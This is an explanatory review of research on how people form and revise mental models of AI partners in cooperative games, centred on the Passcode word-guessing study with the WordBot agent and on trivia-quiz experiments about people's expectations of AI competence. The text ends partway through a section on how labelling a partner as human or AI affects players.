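# How people form and revise mental models of AI partners in cooperative games

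## What a mental model of an AI partner is and how it is measured

A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system behaves, used to predict what the system will do and to decide how to act on it. Drivers have a mental model of their brakes, for example, and people who play a game with an artificial intelligence (AI) partner soon form one of what the AI knows, how it chooses its moves and where it fails. The idea comes from cognitive psychology. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, borrowed it to explain why people use, trust or reject a machine. Cooperative games are a good setting for these researchers to observe how mental models form and change, although they can only do so indirectly.

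### Mental models and conceptual models

Norman (1983), in a chapter of *Mental Models*, distinguished four easily confused things: the target system, *t*; a conceptual model of it, *C(t)*; the user's mental model of it, *M(t)*; and the researcher's account of that mental model, *C(M(t))*, or "a model of a model". The conceptual model is an accurate and consistent description that teachers, designers or scientists build on purpose, while the user's mental model develops through use.

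Here, *t* is the AI partner. The conceptual model, *C(t)*, might include the fact that the AI keeps no memory of earlier rounds, while the player's mental model, *M(t)*, includes the belief that it learns from her mistakes. The difference between these two models is how wrong the player is about the AI. The researcher's model of the player's mental model, *C(M(t))*, can also differ from *M(t)*, but nobody can measure that error directly because *M(t)* is in the player's head.

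Norman thought a mental model must work well enough for its owner's purposes, but he did not expect it to be a good description of the system. People leave out large parts of a system, forget details they have not used for a while, mix up similar devices, and have trouble "running" a model in their heads to see what would happen. He watched experienced users talk through their steps while they did arithmetic on three types of hand-held calculator. They pressed the CLEAR key several times before a new problem on every type, although only the four-function type needed clearing. One user pressed the ENTER key twice and explained, "its just a superstition, but it makes me feel more comfortable". Norman thought the extra pressing was sensible enough, because one rule that works on every calculator spares the user from keeping several sets of rules apart.

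A definition this loose could cover everything a person knows. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, a review of how engineers and psychologists had used the term, Rouse and Morris (1985) feared that research would end in the finding that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks". They proposed defining a mental model by its uses, which are to describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. They admitted that this does not fully separate a mental model from knowledge in general. Researchers can at least use it to decide what to ask about, and for someone playing with an AI, the predictions matter most.

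Mental models also differ in depth. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, call a mental model functional if it covers only how to use the system, and structural if it also covers how the system works inside. Even the engineers who build a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples, often don't have a ready-made conceptual model of it. Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, point out that a precise description of the network and its training may not match what the system does, so someone also has to study its moves. Their conceptual model of an AI that plays the word-guessing game Passcode covers its global behaviour (how it plays overall), its knowledge distribution (which topics it knows well or badly) and its local behaviour (how it produces a single move).

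### A surprising hint

In an invented round of a word-guessing game, the AI has a secret word and gives one-word hints, and a human player has to guess the word. The first hint is "ice", and she guesses "snow", which is wrong. The second hint is "hot". She has been assuming that every hint will be close in meaning to the secret word, and she can't think of a word close to both "ice" and "hot". She tries "tea", which is also wrong. The third hint is "winter", and she guesses "cold", which wins the round.

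This game is cooperative because the players share a goal and win or lose together. The assumption about hints that she held before "hot" appeared is her prior. The hint "hot" is an anomaly, a move that her current mental model did not lead her to expect. An anomaly need not be a mistake. "Hot" is a reasonable hint for "cold" if the AI sometimes gives opposites, as she can see once she knows the word. If opposites keep turning up over several moves or rounds, the anomaly is persistent.

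After the surprise, she may complain that the AI is broken but keep reading its hints as before, which shows only a passing doubt. Or she may conclude that the AI sometimes gives opposites, so that when it hints "night" in a later round, she thinks of "day" as well as "dark". Only the second response is a revision, meaning a change in her mental model.

Trust and reliance also differ from a mental model. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They treat reliance as a behaviour, which is acting on what the agent offers. They place both in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. A mental model belongs among the beliefs, and a good deal can happen between a person's beliefs about an agent and their reliance on it.

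Trust and reliance can differ in practice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who took advice from an AI. They argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on the AI appropriately, which means accepting its advice when it is right and refusing it when it is wrong. A person may also have to rely on a system without trusting it much. The guesser in the invented round has only the AI's hints, so she will use them even if she thinks the AI is hopeless. Her reliance depends as much on the rules of the game as on her opinion of her partner.

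### Why researchers use cooperative games

A hint like "hot" is of little use to the guesser until she has some idea why the AI chose it, and she wins more rounds when that idea is more accurate. Someone using a spelling checker, by contrast, can judge each correction on its merits with almost no mental model of the checker. The guesser also gets feedback quickly, because she learns the secret word when the round ends and can look back over the hints to see which ones she misread.

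Villareale and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction*, add that failure in a game has minor consequences, so players will try out a hunch. People who use AI for medical diagnosis or loan approval have reason to stick to what they know is safe, which limits both what they learn about the system and what a researcher can observe. Games also repeat the same loop, often with rising difficulty, so a player gets many chances to act on a belief and find that it is wrong. Each recorded move gives the researcher a "snapshot" of the belief behind it.

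How people revise their mental models in games may not carry over to serious work, because a player with nothing at stake may test odd theories about the AI that a doctor would never risk on a patient. A player also can't tell from a lost round alone whether the hint or the guess was poor, so she can keep a wrong model of the AI by blaming whichever suits it.

### Four ways of measuring a mental model

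Researchers can ask players to think aloud as they play, give them a questionnaire, have them predict the AI's next move, or infer what they believe from how they play.

Norman's calculator users thought aloud. This method reveals beliefs that no researcher would have thought to ask about, such as those behind double presses of ENTER, and it records surprise as it occurs. But people can report only what they can put into words. Rouse and Morris cite air traffic controllers who had difficulty describing their "picture" of the traffic, and process control operators whose account of what they would do differed from what they did. They argue that a running commentary reveals what people are thinking about but little about how they are thinking, and they would use it more to generate hypotheses than to test them. Villareale and Zhu make the related point that mental models are often unconscious.

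Asking players to talk through their thinking may also cause some of the revision that researchers record. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a review of ways to test whether users understand an AI, reports that people who explain something to themselves come to understand it better. A player who has to talk through every puzzling hint may therefore change her mind when a silent player would not.

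A questionnaire is quicker, and its answers are easier to compare across players. After the game, the researcher might ask how far the player agrees that the AI remembers earlier rounds, then compare the answers with the conceptual model. But because the researcher chooses the questions, a player who never wondered about the AI's memory will still give an answer, and it may reflect a belief she formed on reading the question. People also overestimate how well they understand complex systems, as *Measures for explainable AI* notes, so asking players how well they understand the AI mostly measures their confidence. A survey at the end also misses how the player's beliefs developed, while a survey in the middle interrupts the game.

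Asking people to predict what an AI will do comes closest to testing what a mental model is for. *Measures for explainable AI* describes one set of experiments in which participants watched a replay of a strategy game between two software agents. The researchers paused the replay after every few decision points and asked what an agent would do next, then, after the move, what it had done and why. These participants only watched and had no partner to cooperate with. The review recommends collecting a confidence rating and a reason with each prediction. Reasons help distinguish a player who predicts that the AI's hint will be an opposite because she has worked out its habit from one who predicts the same hint because she thinks the AI is teasing her. The choice of test cases also matters, since a player may predict hints about food very well but have no idea what the AI will do with place names.

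The last method infers players' beliefs from their moves, without questioning them. Villareale and Zhu tried it with Hey Robot, a board game in which players must get a smart speaker to say a given word without saying it themselves. The speaker does not share the players' goal, so it is a partner only in a loose sense. For the word "flying", a player asked how a bird travels. Later, for "Jurassic Park", players asked questions with more searchable detail, such as which film Richard Attenborough was in during the '90s. The researchers inferred that players had come to think the speaker was picking out keywords and not understanding whole sentences. This interpretation is plausible, but it rests on a preliminary analysis of a single session.

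It is hard to infer a person's beliefs from their play because many different beliefs fit the same moves. Rouse and Morris argue that a person could hold any of infinitely many imperfect models, so a model that reproduces the person's performance may not be the one the person holds. Good performance also does not guarantee good understanding. *Measures for explainable AI* cites an experiment in which people ran a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited and even incorrect.

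The review recommends using more than one method, since a person may do well on one and badly on another. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, examined 88 studies of people's mental models of AI and found that the choice of method depended more on the kind of system and the customs of each research community than on any theory of what a mental model is. Some of the studies tested people's understanding of a particular system, while others investigated their beliefs about AI in general.

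Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, their call for a workshop at the 2027 conference on Intelligent User Interfaces, sort current methods for studying mental models into four families: interviews and open questions, accounts led by the participant such as thinking aloud, structured judgements such as rating scales and prediction tests, and things that participants make or arrange, such as drawings and sorted cards. Each family rests on its own assumptions about what counts as a mental model, so results are hard to compare across studies. Records of play, the data that game researchers favour most, appear in none of the four, which suggests that using them is still far from standard practice.

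The call also lists how to capture change over time as an open question. Newer AI systems make this harder because some of them adapt as people use them. If the AI has changed between the first round and the tenth, a player whose beliefs have changed may have corrected an error, or she may have been right both times.

### When a new answer is not a new model

Suppose a player rates the AI's skill at 80 out of 100 before a baffling hint and at 60 after it. She may have revised her model, but she may also be annoyed or have decided that 80 was a careless answer. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) warn in *The Belief Update Gate* that an unchanged rating can also mislead, because it can hide a change too small to report or result from rounding or fatigue. Even if the 20-point drop reflects a real revision, it does not show what she now expects the AI to do differently. She might think "it is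 worse than I thought" or "it gives opposites as hints", and only the second belief will help her interpret the next hint.

Changes in play are ambiguous for other reasons. Lee and See list several factors besides trust that affect whether people rely on automation, including workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of using it. A guesser with one guess left may play cautiously whatever she believes about her partner. Her play may also change because she is getting better at word games. And a habit can continue after the belief that started it has gone. Some of Norman's calculator users kept pressing keys that they knew they did not need to press.

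How people use an AI system can be a poor measure of how well they understand it. In an experiment outside games, Rismani and colleagues asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant and planted spelling and grammar mistakes in its suggestions. Some participants watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the others watched one that also explained how it works. The people who saw the fuller explanation understood the system better but handed in letters with more grammatical errors, so judging the participants' mental models by their letters would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order. The researchers suspect that feeling well informed made people trust the suggestions too much. The result deserves some caution, because in an eight-person pilot the group without the explanation accepted the larger share of flawed suggestions.

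To show that a player has revised her mental model, a researcher therefore needs her predictions for new cases before and after the anomaly, her reasons for them, and some sign that the change lasts into later rounds. A lower score or a different style of play is not specific enough. A comparison group that never saw the anomaly would help to rule out practice and tiredness as explanations. In the invented example, the researcher could give the guesser the hint "night" several rounds later. Evidence of revision would be that she considers "day", can say why, and does so more often than players who have never seen the AI give an opposite as a hint.

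## The Passcode study of a word-guessing AI

Gero and colleagues, from IBM and Columbia University, wanted to know what a conceptual model of an AI system should include, how people develop their own mental models of one, and what helps make those models accurate. They had people play the word-guessing game Passcode with an AI agent called WordBot. In the first of two studies, 11 people played in a laboratory and thought aloud. In the second, 89 people played online and then filled in a survey. They presented the work in 2020 at CHI, an annual conference on human-computer interaction, where it won a Best Paper award. A year later they condensed it into *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)*.

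The Passcode study's best-known conclusion is that people tend to revise their mental models when an AI partner surprises them. The evidence for this comes mainly from the 11 people in the laboratory.

### The game and the agent

Passcode works like the invented round with "ice" and "hot". The giver offers a one-word hint, the guesser guesses, and they take turns until the guesser finds the target word or runs out of guesses. Columbia University's *Katy Gero Wins Best Paper Award at CHI 2020* gives the example of "salad" and "red" as hints for "tomato". The researchers chose the game because it makes each player think about what the other has in mind.

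In *Passcode*, which describes a demonstration for the 2019 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Gero, Ruis and colleagues mention a trial with 113 online workers. They ran it to check that people and the agent could play successfully together. The agent played quite well, though not perfectly, so players could expect to win some rounds and to get some baffling hints.

The researchers trained WordBot, a neural network, in two stages. They first used word-association data, which psychologists collect by giving people a word and asking for the first related word that comes to mind. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out moves and gets a reward for the ones that work. At each turn, WordBot takes in the current state of the game and information from ConceptNet, a public database of links between everyday words and facts, and produces a hint.

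WordBot sometimes gives an opposite as a hint, probably because it learned from word-association data, in which many people answer "hot" with "cold".

The team trained a separate agent to play the guesser. The laboratory players played with both agents, but the online players played only with the giver. The researchers' description of WordBot's behavior also covers only the giver.

WordBot, a research agent from 2020 that could play only one game, is very different from a current language model. It could produce only a single word, so puzzled players couldn't ask it what a hint meant. One of them said, "Can I know what the AI is?" A chatbot playing Passcode today could explain its hints and could usually draw on earlier rounds in the same conversation, so some beliefs that were wrong about WordBot would be right about a chatbot.

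### A conceptual model of WordBot

The researchers knew how they had built WordBot but could not tell from this how it would play. ConceptNet lists Paris as France's capital and links it to the Louvre, the Eiffel Tower, boulevards and cafes. Yet for the target word "paris", WordBot's hints were "city", "usa" and "plant". Someone who had read only a list of the agent's components would have expected much better hints. Gero and colleagues point out that an agent may have access to a fact without using it effectively.

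They took the three hints as a sign that WordBot knew very little about Paris. The hints may instead refer to Paris, Texas, or to the group of woodland plants whose botanical name is Paris. Nobody can tell from three words whether the agent chose them for that reason, and they would mislead most players either way. But a player who decides that WordBot is ignorant about cities will distrust its next hint about a city, while one who decides that it mixes up the meanings of a word will start looking for second meanings.

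The researchers therefore based their conceptual model partly on analyses of the hints WordBot gave in actual games. The model's three parts are global behaviour, knowledge distribution and local behaviour.

The global part mostly lists things WordBot does not do. It keeps no memory of earlier rounds, has no explicit strategy for ordering its hints, and rarely changes them in response to a wrong guess. If the word is "cold" and the guesser says "snow", a human giver would probably try to steer her away from the weather, but WordBot usually gives the same hint it would have given without her guess.

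WordBot's knowledge is uneven. It has no knowledge of pop culture, which the researchers could have predicted because its training data contained none. Its knowledge of places is limited, with 35% of hints bad, and its knowledge of food and cooking is decent, with 11% of hints bad. Nobody could have worked out those two figures without looking at the hints.

In its local behaviour, WordBot gives synonyms 29% of the time and antonyms 11% of the time. If both figures are shares of all its hints, about 60% of hints are neither, and are presumably looser associations such as "salad" for "tomato". A player who expects only synonyms will therefore be wrong about most hints. WordBot also considers the different senses of a word. In 4% of games, it gives at least one hint that is not highly related to the target.

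The 4% figure is hard to reconcile with the much higher rates of bad hints about places and food. Gero and colleagues do not define "bad" in the extended abstract, but it presumably covers more hints than "not highly related" does. A hint can be related to the target and still be useless to the guesser, as "city" is for "paris", because there are thousands of cities.

The researchers developed their terms partly from what the laboratory players talked about. The model is therefore a good basis for a survey, since it covers matters players wonder about, such as the agent's memory, but it is also more likely to leave out a habit that no player noticed.

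Other researchers have adopted the three parts, although these can overlap. In *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust*, Parakh, Bowers and Feigh plan a study of a military strategy game in which players decide how many aircraft to send out, with advice from two AI agents. They extend global behaviour to include how well an agent does its job and whether it recognises the limits of its own knowledge. They also want to ask players whether the agents' errors follow a pattern, such as more mistakes when two opponents are present, and they class this question under both knowledge distribution and local behaviour. The parts are easier to separate in Passcode, because a word's topic is clearly different from its relation to a hint.

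The model's figures apply only to WordBot, and players may respond quite differently to another agent. *Effects of Communication Directionality and AI Agent Differences in Human-AI Interaction* reports a study in which 199 online participants played a cooperative game and rated their partner's intelligence, likeability and rapport with them. Game results and ratings both differed significantly between AI agents.

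### Thinking aloud in the laboratory

The 11 laboratory participants came from IBM, though some worked in non-technical areas such as operations. Their average age was 22.4, 64% had some coding experience, and all had read about AI in the news. They played alone or in teams of two, using a simple text interface. Each person or team played five games as the giver and five as the guesser, with up to ten guesses per game, and everyone had the same target words in the same order. The researchers then sorted the players' comments from the games and an interview afterwards into ten themes.

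The researchers sorted 100 remarks by theme. The most common theme, with 18 remarks, was anomalies, distress and trust. Players also looked for patterns in the agent's moves within a game (16), discussed synonyms and antonyms (15), wondered what the agent knew (14), and talked about how much it remembered or how much weight to give each hint (12). Another 10 remarks were about steering the agent towards the target word or being steered by it. The rest were requests for explanations (7), reflections on earlier games (5), hesitation over whether to talk about the agent as a person (3) and attempts to take its point of view (2). The counts add up to 102, presumably because one or two remarks fitted more than one theme.

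These counts are of remarks rather than people, so a few talkative players could have made many of the 18 remarks about anomalies. The theme also combines several reactions, none of which is yet a revision of the player's mental model. Some players only noted that a move was unexpected, some felt stupid for not understanding it, and others doubted that the agent was making meaningful moves at all.

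One player said, "Wait so we have 'chill' and 'hectic'. I'm confused." Columbia University's account mentions "hectic" as a hint for "calm", which makes sense of both words, since "chill" is close in meaning to "calm" and "hectic" is its opposite. A guesser who expects only synonyms may reasonably suspect that one of the hints is a mistake. Another player later remarked that the agent could give antonyms, explaining that "I thought it would only do synonyms". This comment is much closer to a revision, because the player describes both an old belief and a new one.

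Players reacted to strange moves in opposite ways. Some were slow to blame the agent, and even when they reviewed a game in which some hints clearly hadn't helped, they found an interpretation that justified those hints. Others blamed the agent at once and were slow to admit that they might have misunderstood how it was relating words.

Either habit could mislead a player, because only some of WordBot's strange hints were sensible. A player who blamed the agent for "hectic" dismissed a good clue, while one who looked for a hidden meaning in an unrelated hint wasted guesses and might also have formed a false theory of how the agent worked. Gero and colleagues do not report how many people reacted in each way, or whether anyone did both.

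The guesser had to guess again before she got another hint, so she had to decide whether to take the last hint seriously. According to Gero and colleagues, these moments "often resulted in a participant changing their mental model" once the player learned the target word.

The target word likely matters so much because it gives the player an example of how WordBot relates hints to targets. During the round, she cannot tell whether "hectic" is a mistake, an opposite or a clue to a meaning she has not thought of. When she learns that the word was "calm", she can see that WordBot was giving an opposite.

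This explanation works only for the games in which the participant was guessing. As giver, she already knew the target word, so the answer could not help her understand the anomaly, which was a strange guess by the AI. The agent gave no reason for its guess. The extended abstract does not give separate results for the two roles, so it is unclear whether players revised their models less often as givers.

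The set-up may also have encouraged people to change their minds. Thinking aloud can improve understanding, and players in teams of two had someone to argue with. In one exchange, a player objected that nobody would say "give" as a hint for "marriage", and another replied that maybe a bot would. A person playing alone and in silence might have dismissed the hint as nonsense.

Players explicitly used an earlier game to decide on their next move in only five remarks. In one, a player said that a round felt like "another 'minute' situation", apparently recalling an earlier target word. These remarks are the best sign in the transcripts that players carried a lesson beyond the round in which they learned it. Players may also draw on earlier games without mentioning them, so five is probably an underestimate.

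### The online study

The researchers used the laboratory results to write a survey and recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These players only guessed, while WordBot gave the hints, and they had up to five guesses per word. Each played 5 or 10 rounds with one of two word lists, which the researchers had balanced for difficulty and topic. The researchers checked all the guesses by hand and removed anyone who was clearly not trying, such as a player who guessed "word" every time, which left 89 people.

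After their last round, the players rated statements about how WordBot worked. The researchers compared the ratings of "winners", who had won at least the median amount, with those of "losers", who had won less. This cutoff is a little arbitrary, since a winner and a loser could differ by a single round.

| Survey item | WordBot's actual behaviour | Winners' mean | Losers' mean | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
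| Adjusts hints to guesses | Rarely | 3.9 | 4.6 | .02 |
| Remembers past games | No | 3.6 | 4.4 | .01 |
| Knows about pop culture | No | 3.7 | 4.3 | .16 |
| Knows about geography and places | Limited (35% of hints bad) | 4.2 | 4.8 | .09 |
| Knows about food and cooking | Decent (11% of hints bad) | 4.4 | 4.8 | .26 |
| Gives many synonym hints | 29% of the time | 5.0 | 5.1 | .62 |
| Gives many antonym hints | 11% of the time | 3.5 | 4.6 | .01 |

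The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if winners and losers did not really differ. At the usual .05 threshold, the two groups differed on three items: whether WordBot adjusts to guesses, whether it remembers past games, and whether it gives many antonyms. Gero and colleagues conclude that winners understood WordBot's global behaviour better, and that losers tended to overestimate its abilities.

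The differences are modest. The extended abstract omits the ends of the rating scale, but Gero and colleagues describe the winners as unsure or doubtful that WordBot remembers past games, which puts the middle of the scale at about 4. On average, losers leaned slightly towards a false belief and winners slightly away from it. Few players can have been confident of the right answer, and according to Columbia University's account, nobody understood the agent perfectly.

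Losers also gave higher average ratings than winners on all seven items. They may have had an inflated view of WordBot, as Gero and colleagues think, or they may have been readier to agree with any statement. It is hard to tell which from the survey, because the accurate answer on memory, adjustment and pop culture is a low rating, so a person who agrees with everything will look badly informed. On food, where 89% of WordBot's hints were acceptable, the losers' higher rating may be more accurate than the winners', although the difference is not statistically significant.

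The question about antonyms has no clear right answer, because WordBot gave them 11% of the time and people can disagree about whether that counts as "many". The two groups had also seen different amounts of evidence. Over five rounds, a player who never wins sees 25 hints, five per round, and should expect two or three antonyms. A player who always wins on the second guess sees 10 hints, two per round, and should expect about one. The losers may have reported more antonyms partly because they had seen more of them.

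The researchers also made several comparisons, which makes a small p-value more likely to arise by chance. A strict correction for the seven items would lower the threshold from .05 to about .007. The result on adjustment would not meet that threshold, and the two results at .01 would be borderline.

Players who had 10 rounds did not differ significantly on any item from players who had 5. Gero and colleagues conclude that playing more games did not make mental models more accurate. This is some evidence against the idea that people correct their mistakes just by spending longer with an AI. But the longer games added only five words, and a study of 89 people could easily miss a small improvement. The researchers also suggest that players may not have played enough to learn which topics WordBot knew about.

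Five more rounds also added very little evidence on some of the questions. WordBot gave a poorly related hint in 4% of games. If these games occurred at random, about 18% of five-round players and 34% of ten-round players would see one, so most people in both groups never would. It is also hard to see how playing more ordinary rounds could teach someone that WordBot does not remember previous rounds. Each round has a new target word, and the hints would look much the same either way.

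### Does a better mental model win more games?

According to Columbia University's account of the study, the people with the best understanding of the agent "were able to play the game the best". Accurate beliefs and winning went together, but the researchers don't know which came first or whether understanding the agent made people better players. They surveyed people only after the last round and could not control how often anyone won.

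An accurate mental model could help. Suppose a player believes that WordBot adjusts its hints to her guesses. She guesses "snow", gets "hot" as her second hint, and thinks she should guess something warmer. If she knew instead that WordBot mostly ignores wrong guesses, she would look for a word related to both hints and have a better chance of finding "cold".

The same argument is less convincing for memory. A player who wrongly thinks that WordBot remembers past games has little reason to read the next hint differently, because the new word has nothing to do with the old ones. If false beliefs caused the losses, we would expect false beliefs about adjustment, which are more misleading, to be more strongly linked to losing. But winners and losers differed in their beliefs about memory at least as much as in their beliefs about adjustment.

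Winning or losing could also have shaped players' beliefs. A player who keeps guessing wrong sees many new hints, and each can look like a reply to her last guess even when it is not, so she may come to believe that WordBot is adjusting to her. A player who guesses the word after one hint never sees what WordBot does after a wrong guess. People who lose may also look for reasons, and those who think the agent is clever may find it easier to blame themselves, as some of the laboratory players did. Gero and colleagues did not measure whom the online players blamed.

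A third possibility is that something else caused both the wins and the accurate beliefs. A careful player, for example, might study the hints more closely, win more often and answer the survey more thoughtfully. The researchers ruled out some obvious candidates. Win rates did not differ by age, education or whether English was the player's first language, and they were unrelated to experience with word games, machine learning or coding. But the researchers did not report a measure of attention or of skill at word association, either of which could matter more than any of these factors.

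An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could tell a random half of the players beforehand that WordBot gives opposites and makes little use of wrong guesses, then see whether they win more rounds than the other half. To test the reverse, they could give a random half easier words and see whether the extra wins lead to more accurate beliefs. The two word lists in the online study could not be used for this because the researchers had made them equally difficult.

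### What the researchers concluded about anomalies

Gero and colleagues conclude in their extended abstract that "people tend to revise their mental model in the face of anomalies". Villareale and Zhu repeat the finding almost word for word and add that it is based on what people said aloud and in a survey, without any analysis of how they played.

Almost the only support for the finding is the remark that moments of confusion "often" led participants to change their mental models. Gero and colleagues don't report how many such changes occurred, or how many anomalies led to no change. The online survey can't supply these numbers, because players answered it only once.

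Neither version of the finding covers persistent anomalies. Gero and colleagues do not compare players who met one surprising hint with players who met several of the same kind, and the laboratory study was badly suited to that comparison because everyone had the same words in the same order. They leave how people revise mental models over time to future work in the abstract of the CHI paper.

Columbia University's account comes closest to making a claim about persistence. It gives "hectic" and "calm" as an example of a wrong mental model that a person corrected "over the course of several games", which suggests that one antonym was not always enough. But this is a single example in a news item, and repetition may not be why the player needed several games. She might have dismissed the first few antonyms as mistakes until they became too frequent to ignore, in which case persistence changed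 her mind. Or she might have learned nothing until one antonym was so obvious, once she knew the target word, that it was enough by itself.

Some beliefs may also be easier to revise than others. Gero and colleagues cite Greca and Moreira, who found in research on science teaching that people have difficulty changing their first mental models and suggested enriching those models instead of overhauling them. A player who learns that WordBot gives antonyms enriches her model, since she can keep her belief about synonyms and add to it. To learn that WordBot has no memory, she has to give up a belief, and she never gets an answer at the end of the round that proves her wrong.

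Parakh and colleagues plan to track more closely how players revise their mental models in an aircraft game. Players will complete six rounds after practice and answer a questionnaire after every round. Only one of the two groups will see how confident the AI agents are, but both will meet the same number of anomalies, so the study could show when beliefs change but could not isolate the effect of repeated anomalies. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to vary the number of anomalies, as some experiments on AI errors have done.

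## What players expect before the first move

Gero and colleagues surveyed the online Passcode players only at the end, so their study can't show which wrong beliefs about WordBot the players formed during the game and which they already had. Players do start with expectations of a new partner. What they have heard about AI can shape these expectations, as can how hard they would find the task themselves and, for many, their experience with other AI systems.

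A prior can concern the partner's abilities or its goals. A player may expect an AI to know every capital city and also expect it to keep the winnings for itself. Psychologists make a similar distinction between competence and warmth in how people judge one another. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) applied it to the metaphors that designers use for AI agents, such as a toddler, a wry teenager or an experienced butler. In Passcode, the AI's intentions hardly matter, because both players win together and WordBot has nothing to gain from a bad hint. Intentions matter more in games where one player can profit at the other's expense, which is where researchers have mostly studied them.

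### Guessing an AI's quiz score

Some of the most detailed measurements of expected competence come from a trivia quiz, not a cooperative game. For *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 sets of 12 questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics in January 2023. After each set, they estimated how many questions they and another agent had each got right. For about half of the participants, the other agent was a person who had taken the quiz earlier, and for the rest it was an AI system. Participants did not work with this agent, but they could earn a bonus of up to $2 for estimating its scores accurately.

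A third of the participants never saw any true scores, so their estimates are the best evidence of people's priors. On average, they thought the AI got 3.0 more questions right per set than they did. Participants judging another person put the difference at 0.8.

The remaining participants saw both true scores after every set. The researchers had chosen AI systems that were about as accurate as the human agents on each topic, so participants who learned fully from the scores would have rated the two about equally. Participants adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person, and an inaccurate AI about 0.2 questions higher. Among people who saw no scores, the gap was 2.2 questions, so feedback seems to have removed most of the bias.

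High expectations of the AI were wrong here because the researchers had deliberately picked older language models, such as versions of GPT-3, that did no better than people. A leading model today would probably get nearly all the questions right, so the same expectations would be much more accurate.

### Working back from estimates to beliefs

If a participant guesses that the AI got 6 out of 12 on a set about art, she may think that the AI is weak or that the questions were hard. Kelly and colleagues separated these beliefs with item response theory, a method that researchers in education use to analyse test results. It sets a person's ability against a question's difficulty, or in this case the difficulty of a whole set:

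*score* = *f*(*a* − *d*)

Here *a* is the person's ability, *d* is the difficulty of the set, and *f* converts the difference into a number of correct answers, with some random variation. Kelly and colleagues first convert the difference into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)). If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50% and the score is about 6 out of 12. If ability is one unit higher, the probability is 73% and the score is about 9.

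Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly. But a person who outscores others on the same sets probably has more ability, and a set on which most people do badly is probably harder. With enough scores, a computer can find the abilities and difficulties that best fit the scores.

A school would put its pupils' real scores into the formula. Kelly and colleagues also put in each participant's estimates of the other agent's scores. The formula then gives the ability the participant believes the agent has and how hard she believes each set is for it. In Norman's terms, this is a *C(M(t))*, a researcher's model of someone's mental model, and its accuracy depends on the assumption that people's beliefs fit the formula.

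For questions about cities, the researchers calculated that participants put an accurate AI's chance of a right answer 27 percentage points above their own, and an equally accurate person's chance 16 points above their own.

### Equally good at everything

Kelly and colleagues then tested whether people credit an AI with one general ability or with a separate ability for each of four topics. They fitted both versions of the formula to each participant's first 12 sets and used them to predict that participant's estimates for the last four sets. The version with separate abilities predicted better, so participants thought the AI was better at some topics than others.

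People who thought the AI was good at one topic, such as art history, usually thought it was good at others, such as cities. This link was much weaker when they judged another person. In fact, performance on different topics was about as closely linked in the AI systems as in the people.

The less accurate AI correctly answered 62.5% of questions about mathematics, 52.1% about video games, 31.3% about cities and 29.2% about art history. In the first round, participants expected it to score similarly on art history, video games and cities. They then lowered their estimates for all four topics, although they had underestimated the AI on mathematics and video games from the start. By the last round, their estimates varied by topic, but less than its actual scores did. Participants had seen only three scores per topic before their final estimates, which may be too few to learn how the AI's knowledge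 varied.

A Passcode player with the same prior could easily misjudge WordBot, which was much better at food than at places. After a few useless hints about cities, she might distrust its hints about food too.

### Starting from one's own abilities

People can also judge what a partner will find easy by what they find easy themselves. Kelly and colleagues found that participants who thought they had done badly on a set expected another person to have done worse on it too. Their predictions for the AI depended much less on how well they thought they had done.

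The researchers compared three versions of the formula. In the first, participants judge the other agent exactly as they judge themselves. In the second, they start from their own ability and adjust up or down, but assume that the agent finds the same sets hard. In the third, they judge the agent independently of themselves. Among participants who saw true scores, the second version best predicted judgements of people, and the third best predicted judgements of the AI. The researchers conclude that self-perception matters less when people think about an AI.

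The result was slightly different for participants who saw no scores, who are a better guide to what people expect at the outset. Assuming that they started from their own abilities predicted their estimates of the AI a little better than assuming that they judged it independently. This suggests that people use their own abilities to form a first impression of an AI and rely on them less once they have seen how it performs.

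This starting point can mislead a player, because an AI may struggle with things she finds easy. A film fan might expect WordBot to give good hints for the title of a famous film, but WordBot has no knowledge of pop culture.

### What the label changes in a word game

Calling a partner an AI can change how people feel about it without changing how well they play. In a 2020 online experiment, 164 people played a cooperative word-association game, and the researchers led some to believe their partner was an AI and others to believe it was human. Those who believed it was human found it more likeable, intelligent and creative, felt more rapport with it and described it in more positive words, but the two groups did not differ in how often they won or how many turns they needed.

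People thought an AI was less intelligent in this word-association game, although Kelly and colleagues' participants expected one to beat other people at trivia. Trivia tests knowledge of facts, while word association depends on guessing what someone else has in mind, which people may think humans do better. The players also rated their partner just after playing, so their ratings reflect the game as well as their priors.

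It is hard to tell whether players are responding to a partner's label as human or AI or to the partner's behavior. Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, varied the two separately. In their game, two players write a word at the same time, see both words, and repeat until their words match. Twenty people in the United Kingdom played some games with a human and some with the language model GPT-4o. The researchers mislabeled the partner in half of the games with each.

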